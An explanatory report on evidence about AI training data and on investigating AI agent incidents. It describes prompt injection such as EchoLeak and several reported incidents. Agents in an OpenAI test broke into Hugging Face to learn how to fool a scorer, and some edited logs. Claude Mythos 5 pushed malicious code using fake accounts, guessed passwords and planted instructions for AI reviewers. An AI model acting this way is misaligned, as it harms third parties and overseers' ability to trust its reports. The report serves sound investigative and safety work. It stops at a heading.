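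A product with web search may copy a passage from a page it has just fetched. Testers can reduce this risk by using an API with search turned off, although they have to trust the provider that it is off. The recent novel in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence against retrieval, but a book a few weeks old has fewer online copies for a search to find than *Harry Potter* does.

The model may also have learned the passage from a quotation. To test whether Llama 3.1 had memorised *The Hunger Games*, Cooper and colleagues used a later book in the same series, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, as a control. The later book repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the training data, so they had to remove the quotations first.

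When a model reproduces very long passages of a book, quotations elsewhere are a poor explanation. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) extracted passages of up to about 460 words from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 after training them further on text that excluded the test books. They searched for the passages in two collections of web pages with more than 8 trillion tokens in total. About 90 per cent of the passages longer than 150 words were in neither, whereas 80 of the 81 test books were in Books3 or LibGen, two large collections of pirated books. This suggests that the companies trained on complete copies, although the passages could be on web pages outside the two collections. It does not show where the companies got the copies.

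A model may also output a passage because the prompt supplied it. When Cooper and colleagues asked a chat version of OLMo to repeat passages they gave it, it repeated new passages as reliably as old ones. Less obvious methods have the same fault. One published method searches for any short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. It succeeded with a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but Cooper and colleagues also made it work with a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

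### A dispute over short matches

Liu and colleagues' best-known claim is that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books. Cooper disputes it because the figure counts every match of five words or more, pooled across 100 outputs per excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed plot summaries. If a summary says that Frodo and his companion Sam decided to go down to the marsh, a capable model could write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having seen the book. Liu and colleagues removed phrases that appeared word for word in the prompt, but this would not catch a sentence that the model assembled from words scattered through the prompt.

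Cooper asks for a control that runs the whole procedure on books published after the models' training. Liu and colleagues report controls with unrelated books, where chance matches were well below their results. But a summary of an unrelated book would not supply the tested book's names and events, so these controls provide little evidence about leakage from the prompt.

In their experiments across different authors, 76.6 per cent of the words they counted came from matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6 per cent from matches of at least 50. The headline percentages are therefore weak measures of memorisation. The long passages are much harder to explain without memorisation, and Cooper accepts them as genuine extraction. With GPT-4o, matches of at least 50 words covered 68.9 per cent of *Coraline*.

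### Memorised text that rarely comes out

With a model's weights, a researcher can calculate the probability of a passage without waiting for the model to output it. Cooper and colleagues did this for books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data. For each book, they found the highest probability the model gave to any 50-token passage in a newer book by the same author, excluding quotations. They counted a passage in the older book as memorised only if its probability was higher than that.

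By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3 per cent of the book was in passages that the model would almost certainly reproduce word for word within 100,000 attempts. The probability thresholds for counting a passage as memorised were as low as 10⁻²⁷, so the model would practically never output some of the memorised passages. The test found almost no memorised text from another book, *Killer Instinct*, although that book was in the training data. Someone with access to the weights may therefore still be unable to show that a model trained on a text, and someone with only the outputs can learn even less.

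### From a score to a verdict

Models do not reproduce most of their training texts word for word, but they may still predict those texts slightly better than if they had not been trained on them. Membership inference tries to detect this difference. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) defined the task as deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data, using only black-box access to the model. They tested models from commercial services run by Google and Amazon, and one of their datasets contained hospital discharge records.

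For a language model, the tester calculates a score s for a text x and compares it with a threshold λ:

if s(x) ≥ λ, call x a member of the training data; otherwise, call it a non-member

A simple score is the average log probability the model assigns per token. If the threshold is −2.3, a text that scores −2.1 is classified as training data. But a press release full of stock phrases may score −1.8 even if it wasn't in the training data, and an unusual poem that was in it may score −4. One common correction divides the score by the text's size after ordinary file compression, because repetitive text is easier to predict.

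Researchers often summarise such tests by their AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 methods on OLMo 2 models, with members and non-members matched for features such as vocabulary and, where possible, date. The compression method, one of the simplest, reached the best average AUC, 0.68. When the two groups did not match, AUCs shifted by as much as 0.42, so a method that appears to detect training may only be detecting a difference in style or date.

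### The missing comparison model

Zhang and colleagues argue that membership inference cannot prove that a commercial model trained on a given text. The proof would have to show that the score would be unusual if the model had not trained on it. The false positive rate is therefore

FPR = Pr[ s(f, x) ≥ λ ], for models f trained in the same way on the same data without x

To estimate this rate, someone would have to train comparable models without the text. Outsiders do not know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and training even one large model is extremely expensive.

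Testing other texts on the existing model measures a different quantity. A newspaper might compare its old articles with ones it published after the training data ended, but the new articles mention new events and people, which could make them less predictable. Choosing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference. But if the company copied the newspaper's site a year earlier, none of the chosen articles were in the training data.

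Unpublished drafts don't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, with Leo Osborne equally likely. A model that had never seen the books would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because the web is full of discussion of Harry Potter. Publishing a text influences what other people write, and the model may have trained on their writing.

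An experiment with a real comparison model confirms that related texts can have this effect. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's pre-training with 0.135 per cent of the tokens replaced. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one document from each pair to add. The comparison model was the original OLMo 2 1B, which had not been trained on the added documents.

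Adding an arXiv paper to the training data raised that paper's average log probability per token by 0.023 more than that of the paper it was paired with. But arXiv papers that were not added also became more predictable, by 0.042, apparently because the model had seen other papers of the same kind. A tester who only compared the two models could easily accuse the developer of using a paper that it had not used.

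### How well stronger tests work

Even with the twin for comparison, Banaei and colleagues could seldom identify an individual document that the model had been trained on only once. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, their main test detected 3.8 per cent of the added documents. If 100 of 10,000 candidate texts were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about four of them and wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900. A more refined score raised the detection rate to 8.8 per cent, but it would still wrongly flag about eleven texts for every one it flagged correctly.

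Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), using more than 4,000 comparison models of up to a billion parameters. Under realistic training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7. For one small model, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they halved the data and trained on it twice. Repetition also helped in Banaei and colleagues' experiment, where the test caught most papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times.

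Evidence about a whole collection is much stronger, because small differences add up. With the twin as the comparison model, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. They needed 14 pairs with a comparison model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the published model from before the final stage.

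These results weaken Zhang and colleagues' objection for models with public training data and code, since others can train a close comparison model. They do not help much with a proprietary model, because training a close comparison model would require nearly all of the proprietary model's training data, and anyone with that data could search it for the disputed text instead.

### Random markers planted in advance

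A publisher can avoid the need for a comparison model by planning ahead. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a random string in a web page where crawlers will copy it but readers will not see it. Suppose that the publisher draws the string at random from a list of 1,000 and keeps the other 999 secret. After the model comes out, the publisher ranks all 1,000 by the probability the model gives them. If the model never trained on the published string, the string is no more likely than any other to come near the top, so

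FPR ≤ k / N

where N is the number of strings and k is the lowest rank that counts as a detection. A place in the top ten gives a false positive rate of at most 1 per cent. This holds however strangely the model behaves, because the random choice of string had nothing to do with the model.

The ranking requires log probabilities, but a longer marker could also work with the model's text output alone. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so if the number was not in the prompt, a model would have a one in a billion chance of completing the article correctly by guessing. With 1,000 attempts, the chance would still be only one in a million.

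Markers cannot help with text that a developer has already collected. The developer's filters may also remove a meaningless string, and a string that appears only once in the training data may leave no detectable trace in the model. A publisher who finds no sign of a marker therefore cannot rule out that the developer collected text from the site.

Watermarks spread the random choice throughout the text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the publisher must be willing to let software choose some of the words, slightly favouring green ones. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up some of the preference, so the publisher can look for an excess of green words in its output. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected such training when only 5 per cent of the training text had a watermark.

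### Comparing published and shuffled orders

Benchmarks, the sets of questions that researchers use to compare models, often list their questions in no particular order. A model that has never seen the file should then have no preference for the published order, while a model that trained on it may have memorised which question follows which. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) presents a test based on this difference that needs neither the weights nor the training data.

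In its simplest form, the tester calculates the log probability of the whole file in its published order and in m random orders. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled orders at least as probable as the published one) / (m + 1)

Suppose that 3 of 999 shuffled orders have a log probability at least as high as the published order's. Then p = (3 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.004. A model that had never seen the file would produce a result this extreme at most four times in 1,000. If no shuffled order scored as high, p would be 0.001, the lowest value that 999 shuffles can give.

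The test could detect files of only 1,000 questions that appeared a few times in the training data, even in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Oren and colleagues found little evidence of widespread contamination in the four public models they audited. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later used the test on several open 7-billion-parameter models, with a threshold of 0.001, and reported contamination in all except the base version of Gemma. The test flagged the chat version of Gemma, so the benchmarks may have entered during post-training, or the test may have missed them in the base model.

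A low p-value is convincing only if the published order is arbitrary. If the questions get harder or follow the chapters of a textbook, a model may assign that order a higher probability without having been trained on the file. A high p-value does not rule out training on the questions, because the developer may have shuffled them first.

The test also requires the log probability of text that the tester supplies, but chat APIs that return log probabilities usually do so only for the model's output. OpenAI still returns some log probabilities, but Google's newer models and Claude return none. Outsiders can run the test on any model with public weights, but for most proprietary models they would need the provider to calculate the scores.

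### Tokenizers, rare tokens and cutoff dates

Some companies publish a hosted model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, so that customers can estimate their bills. Developers often build a tokenizer by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The order of the merges therefore contains information about the text the developer used.

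As an example with invented numbers, suppose that "th" makes up 3 per cent of character pairs in English prose and 1 per cent in computer code, and that double spaces make up 0.1 per cent in prose and 5 per cent in code. If the tokenizer merged double spaces before "th", and the text was a mixture of the two with a share c of code, then

5c + 0.1(1 − c) ≥ 1c + 3(1 − c)

which means that c was at least 42 per cent. Later merges give further inequalities and narrow the range.

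If the vocabulary contains a single token for an obscure username, that name was common in the text used to build the tokenizer, perhaps because a crawler had copied a forum where the user was active. But the developer may have trained the model on a different sample of text, or reused an old tokenizer. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the tokenizer as a separate target for membership inference. A positive result would show that particular data was used to build the tokenizer, but would only suggest that the model was trained on it.

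A model's knowledge of recent events gives a rough date for its training data. If a model without web search can describe an event that nobody could have predicted, it must have received text written after the event, either in training or in its system prompt. Ignorance of an event is weaker evidence, since the model may have seen only a few reports of it. Zhang and colleagues note that official cutoff dates are unreliable. A developer may have collected some sources long before the stated date, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include some material from after that date.

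### Accusations of distillation

Sometimes the disputed training data is another model's output. Training a model on the outputs of another, usually more capable, model is called distillation. In an advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of large-scale distillation. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The advisory also said that the Chinese government was probably aware of this, as Defense One reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

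The accusation combines two claims: that the companies collected the replies, and that they trained on them. Different parties hold the evidence for each.

| Who has the evidence | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, from the models' outputs | That one model shares another's style, mistakes or name | Whether the shared text came from direct queries, a bought dataset or the open web |
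| US companies, from account logs | Which accounts sent which requests, how many, and whether they acted together | Who controlled the accounts, and what they did with the replies |
| Chinese companies, from training records | Whether the replies were in the training data, and of which model | Whether the records are complete |

Evidence from outsiders is the weakest. Tian found that DeepSeek often calls itself ChatGPT, but a model could learn this from the many ChatGPT conversations on the web, without anyone querying ChatGPT to collect training data.

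Account logs are much better evidence of collection. Lawfare reports that Anthropic had earlier accused Chinese labs of conducting 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look suspicious for any one customer. The case depends on showing that the accounts were connected, for instance through shared payment details or similar prompts. According to CyberScoop, the September advisory also alleges that the companies spread requests across accounts and platforms. Even a well-documented campaign would not prove that a company trained on the outputs, since it might also query a rival's model to evaluate it.

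Several of the accused companies publish the weights of some models, so the US company could use its logs to test directly whether those models were trained on its replies. Each logged reply is a random draw from the replies that the US model could have given. The US company could generate 99 more replies to the same prompt with the same version of its model, then rank all 100 by their probability under the Chinese model. If the Chinese model had never trained on the logged reply, or on text derived from it, that reply would have only a 1 per cent chance of coming first. A single reply would probably have too little effect on the Chinese model to detect, but the company could combine the ranks of thousands. If the logged replies ranked clearly higher than chance would predict, that would be strong evidence that they had reached the training data, though not that the Chinese company had collected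 them itself.

Training records could show this more directly. If investigators found thousands of the logged replies in a company's training data, there would be little doubt that the company had used them. Finding none would be less conclusive. The records might be forged, and even if they were genuine, the company might have rewritten the replies before training or used the US model only to grade its own model's answers. Neither would leave verbatim copies in the data.

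## Incident investigations from logs, configuration and code

When an AI agent does damage, investigators need a record of what the model received and returned during the incident, which training records don't contain. The software around the model can store every message, tool call and result, and investigators who obtain these logs can often reconstruct the incident step by step. They usually need more than the logs to find out why the agent acted as it did.

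### Three kinds of cause

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted a method that aviation and other dangerous industries use to investigate human error. Those industries look for a chain of causes that runs from an organisation's practices to the final mistake. For AI agents, the framework has three kinds of cause:

- System factors are built into the agent and stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes text between the model and its tools.
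- Contextual factors belong to one use of the agent: the task, the tools it could reach and the information it received.
- Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent handled the task. It may overlook an input, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly. Ezell and colleagues use the term to sort behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do.

One incident can have causes in the scaffolding, the input and the model. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions, a trick called prompt injection, and sends its user's private data to a stranger. The scaffolding failed to filter the page, the page was malicious, and the model treated the page's text as an order. Each cause calls for a different fix, which a different party may have to make.

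The framework also links each kind of cause to the records that could reveal it:

| Record | Causes it can reveal |
|---|---|
| User's prompts, and the pages and files the agent read | Contextual |
| Versions, permissions and errors of the tools | Contextual |
| Scaffolding logs, system documentation and change logs | System |
| The model's reasoning, replies and actions | All three |
| Exact model version and settings, and access to the system | All three, mainly by allowing a reconstruction |

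The record of what the model wrote and did is the most versatile, but it may not be kept. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing. Even a full log can lack important information. For example, a web-browsing agent's log may not show that the user accepted a site's data policy in an earlier session.

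### What outsiders could tell about Copilot and Grok

Public information often identifies the contextual cause and leaves the others uncertain. In 2025 researchers reported a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, without any action by the user. After Microsoft fixed the flaw, Ezell and colleagues tried to explain it using only the published advisories.

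Outsiders could tell that the attack came in through the inbox, and that Copilot's scaffolding had stopped neither the malicious email nor the disclosure. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a request from the user, or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Clearer labels showing who wrote each piece of text might fix the first fault, while the second might need different training. To find out which fault occurred, outsiders would need the email, the prompts that the scaffolding built from it, and the model's reasoning and outputs. They would also need Microsoft's change log to judge whether the repair was adequate.

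A system prompt can cause an incident across many users at once. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. xAI said that someone had modified the system prompt to direct Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Outsiders could see that unrelated users were getting the same strange replies, which made a cause in the system far more likely than anything the users had typed. But a change to the weights could have produced the same replies, so outsiders had to rely on xAI's statement to attribute them to the prompt.

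A company can make such an explanation easier to check by publishing its system prompts in a code repository, which stores every version with the date of each change. A new line added just before the behaviour starts is good evidence for the explanation. A tester can strengthen that evidence by sending the same questions to the same model through the API, once with the old prompt and once with the new one. However, an employee could edit the live prompt without updating the repository, so an unchanged repository does not prove that the live prompt was unchanged.

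### The attack on Hugging Face

Investigators who work inside a company can see far more. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measured how well agents could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and published the results as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

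OpenAI provided two main sets of records. One contained about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, of the agents' actions and raw chains of thought. The other contained about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. Most entries were fragments of files, and the researchers reassembled all the entries into more than 70,000 messages and files.

They could reconstruct much of the incident from these records. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found the board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn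 how the scorer worked.

The chains of thought also gave evidence about why agents joined. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but reasoned that it would help the group's research into cheating. Of 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly took part. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the impossible tasks were a contextual factor, the weak isolation a system factor, and the choice to join an error in decision-making.

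### Were the records complete?

The researchers first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen this way contains few agents that stayed out of the attack, so it cannot show how common it was for agents to join. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI ran a broader search for every agent that had used the main board, which produced 1,196 transcripts. With the extra data, the researchers corrected some mistakes. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

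To test the larger set, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. The result suggested that the agents in the set wrote well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 can't give much more precision, because even if every message had been found, under the 3/n rule up to 3 per cent could still have come from agents outside the set. Many transcripts were also missing short stretches, and the researchers estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

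The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They also found that agents had communicated through other channels, although these seem to have carried only a small share of the messages.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched its records for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a group of transcripts from other tests with internet access because of an error about which tests had that access. More careful reading of the 141,000 transcripts would not have revealed the error. Anthropic discovered the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and they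 contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, but found no further case as serious.

### Altered records

At OpenAI, some of the agents under investigation had edited the company's logs. Investigators normally worry that the company itself might do this. METR found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. Those it found were all small, obvious experiments and did little to distort the account of the attack.

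The researchers looked for subtler alterations and found none, but a successful one might leave no sign. They could not rule out that they had missed alterations on a large scale, but thought it unlikely, because agents capable of perfect alterations would probably have made some visible, imperfect ones first. They also could not rule out that agents had edited the message board, because agents had gained control of the system that stored it before OpenAI made the copy.

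The agents showed great interest in changing the record of their actions but almost none in disguising their reasoning. METR was unsure why, but one possibility it raises is that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought, so the agents may never have learned to expect a scorer to read them. If so, the agents' reasoning was a more candid source than it would have been if they had been trained to make it look good.

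OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes it. OpenAI limited the report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so readers must rely on paraphrase for some of the evidence.

### Investigating agents with agents

More than a thousand transcripts of that length were too many for three researchers to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers spot-checked and found hard to interpret and often wrong. One agent overlooked a large part of the data when it drew a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

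The analyst agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When an agent in the attack gave a malicious code change a harmless description, the first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to check, suggested that the first had overstated the problem because the other agents on the board had approved the change. The analysts ran on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had lied, although it noticed no case of them doing so.

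These weaknesses make the general account of motives less certain than the order of events. A person can check a quotation or a single command against the transcript in minutes, but checking a statement about what hundreds of agents typically intended requires reading a good sample of the transcripts.

### What the inquiry left open

The researchers could not prompt the main model, so they could not test whether the agents would have stayed out of the attack if, for example, their tasks had been possible. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

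METR and OpenAI had agreed in advance on seven questions about the models, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the influence of the test. The most important omission was how the behaviour had arisen in training and how OpenAI could correct it. The inquiry also left out whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day. The outside researchers had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims.

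The transcripts therefore only partly explain why an agent joined. They show that it was trying to help its peers, as far as its reasoning can be trusted, but not why training had produced a model that would break into another company's servers to do so. METR has since called for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

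### How a replay works

Running the model again allows an investigator to test an explanation. The investigator restores the text that the model had in front of it at some point before the incident, lets it continue, and records what it does. Because outputs vary, the investigator repeats the run many times and calculates a rate. The next step is to change one thing in the text and measure the rate again:

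effect of the change = rate with the change − rate without it

Suppose the agent that sent private data to a stranger does so again in 30 of 100 replays with the original web page, and in five of 100 replays with the hidden instructions removed. The instructions raised the rate by 25 percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 10 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

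The same figures can be used to estimate the probability that the hidden instructions caused the original leak. If the instructions never prevent a leak that would otherwise have happened, 25 of the 30 leaks occurred only because of them, so the probability is about 25/30, or 83 per cent. The log alone could show that the agent had read the instructions, but not how much difference they made.

If a replay begins just before the harmful action, the restored text already contains everything the agent had decided. The replay can then show what would have stopped the agent at the last moment, but not what would have kept it from starting.

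### The UK test incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used replays to study an incident in its own tests. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. Each agent had to find protected data in a simulated network. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

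In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose developer was not involved in the test, and used fake accounts to press for its approval. The developer never accepted the code, and the institute found that no harm had resulted.

The settings of the test explain part of this. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the instructions in some versions of the exercise also mistakenly put the network that agents needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 had these instructions in ten runs and tried the forbidden route in seven. An investigator can establish all of this from configuration files and logs, without any theory about the model.

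The logs did not show what the agent thought its targets were. In its reasoning, it called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In August the institute said it was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### What the replays found

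Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied that question for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In long tasks, the scaffolding regularly replaces the earlier transcript with a summary to keep the text within the model's context. They produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the agent was on the real internet.

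In some runs from each edited summary, Mythos 5 continued the task for up to 50 turns, while another program invented realistic responses to its tool calls so that nothing reached the internet. In other runs, the model was asked directly about the developer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. Only a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" made a large difference, and even then the model attacked in three of 25 runs (12 per cent). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

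These results are strong evidence against a simple misunderstanding. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it lacked evidence that the developer was real, providing that evidence should have reduced the attacks. But the replays started when the attack was already under way, so they do not show whether the same evidence would have helped at the beginning. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising the harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

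Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that let it continue. They listed 15 types of argument that they judged clearly invalid and counted how often each model used them when asked whether the developer was real. In one of these arguments, Mythos 5 noted that the developer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and took this as a sign that the developer was an AI agent. Human developers who use such assistants keep these files too, so finding one does not change the odds that the developer is an AI agent.

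Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than any other model tested, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability does not explain this. Every invalid argument favoured the view that the developer was simulated. Mythos 5 also expressed this view more often as the task went on, although the evidence did not support it.

Alternatively, a model that has mostly seen hacking exercises in simulated networks might expect any target to be simulated, whether or not this suits its task. In these experiments "simulated" was always the convenient answer, so the results cannot fully separate a habit of self-justification from a strong expectation that targets are simulated. A test in which the agent could continue only if its target were real would help distinguish them.

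### A model's account of its own motives

Models' actions can contradict their answers, which is a reason to give little weight to a model's statements about itself, such as the PocketOS agent's confession. Six of the seven models in the replays frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would cause real harm. An investigator who had only their answers would have predicted that they would not attack.

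The answers also depend on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear in three models instead of six. And a question can prompt a thought that played no visible part in the original run. In a separate set of simulated exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) was being tested in only 2 per cent of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only the later answers might conclude that it had suspected this during the run.

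The chain of thought is better evidence, because the model writes it before it acts and it can affect what the model does next. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they could not have understood the incident without it. But it can be incomplete. The reasoning explicitly considered harm to real people in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model. In the other runs, the investigators could not tell whether the model had not considered the harm or had considered it without writing it down. Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. In December 2026 the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes the chain of thought a less complete record.

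### Replays on a different model

A replay can mislead if the model has changed since the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
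| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The attack rate of Mythos 5.1 was 200 times lower than that of its predecessor, Mythos 5. If a provider made such an update without changing the model's name, an outsider who later replayed the July incident would see almost no attacks, and might wrongly conclude that the original attack was a fluke or that the log had been edited. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask for the exact model version and the same software environment. A customer can record the version that the API reports, but depends on the provider to keep it available.

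A model may also behave differently because it notices the replay. If it believes nothing is real, it may attack more readily than usual, and if it suspects its conduct is being tested, it may behave better. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of the simulated exercises that its tool results were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their replays of the July incident.

When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, the main reason they gave in their reasoning was that they had met or expected practical obstacles. A rate of zero for GPT-5.5 may therefore reflect the difficulty of the exercises more than the model's restraint.

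### Two assessments of one incident

Anthropic and the institute both published their assessments on 23 October 2026. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, although the two groups had shared transcripts and discussed their findings. Their agreement on what happened is therefore less informative than agreement between groups that had never spoken, but both worked from the same detailed logs, which leave little room for dispute about the events.

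Anthropic studied the main transcript and the transcripts from the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 had gone beyond the exercise. XenoSpectrum reports that the model repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer running the test in six of the eight, and tried to plant instructions for AI programs that might review its code in five. The conduct was therefore not confined to one run. Anthropic judged the incident about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. But it thought the model had departed somewhat less from its task this time, because the model had tried permitted methods first.

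The institute's replays could show which information changed the model's behaviour, and its simulated exercises showed that models from two companies sometimes did the same thing. The institute had the full reasoning of every model it tested, which most outsiders would not get, but it lacked information about training. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded finishing the task too strongly, and that training in good conduct carried over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks. They describe their evidence for the influence of training as relatively indirect.

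Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may be part of the reason its newer models attack less. The institute says it cannot tell whether the models have improved or have become better at recognising tests, because it found that the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. More replays of the same kind would not settle this, since the newer models might recognise those as tests too. Anthropic could instead train two versions of a model that differ only in their alignment training and compare them on tasks that neither version takes for a test. An outside investigator could design this comparison but would need Anthropic to train the models.

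## Court cases that compared outputs with company records

A court can order a company to hand over records that outside investigators could get only with the company's cooperation. In American civil cases this happens during discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. A claimant may start with only a chatbot's replies and later obtain training data, logs and sworn testimony.

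The New York Times compared outputs with company records after it sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023 for copying its articles to build AI models. Other news organisations brought similar cases, including the publishers of the Daily News and the Chicago Tribune, Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. Judge Sidney Stein is now hearing the cases together in New York. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported in November that Stein had yet to decide whether the training was legal. Most public knowledge of the evidence therefore comes from the two sides' filings, parts of which are blacked out.

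### The outputs in Exhibit J

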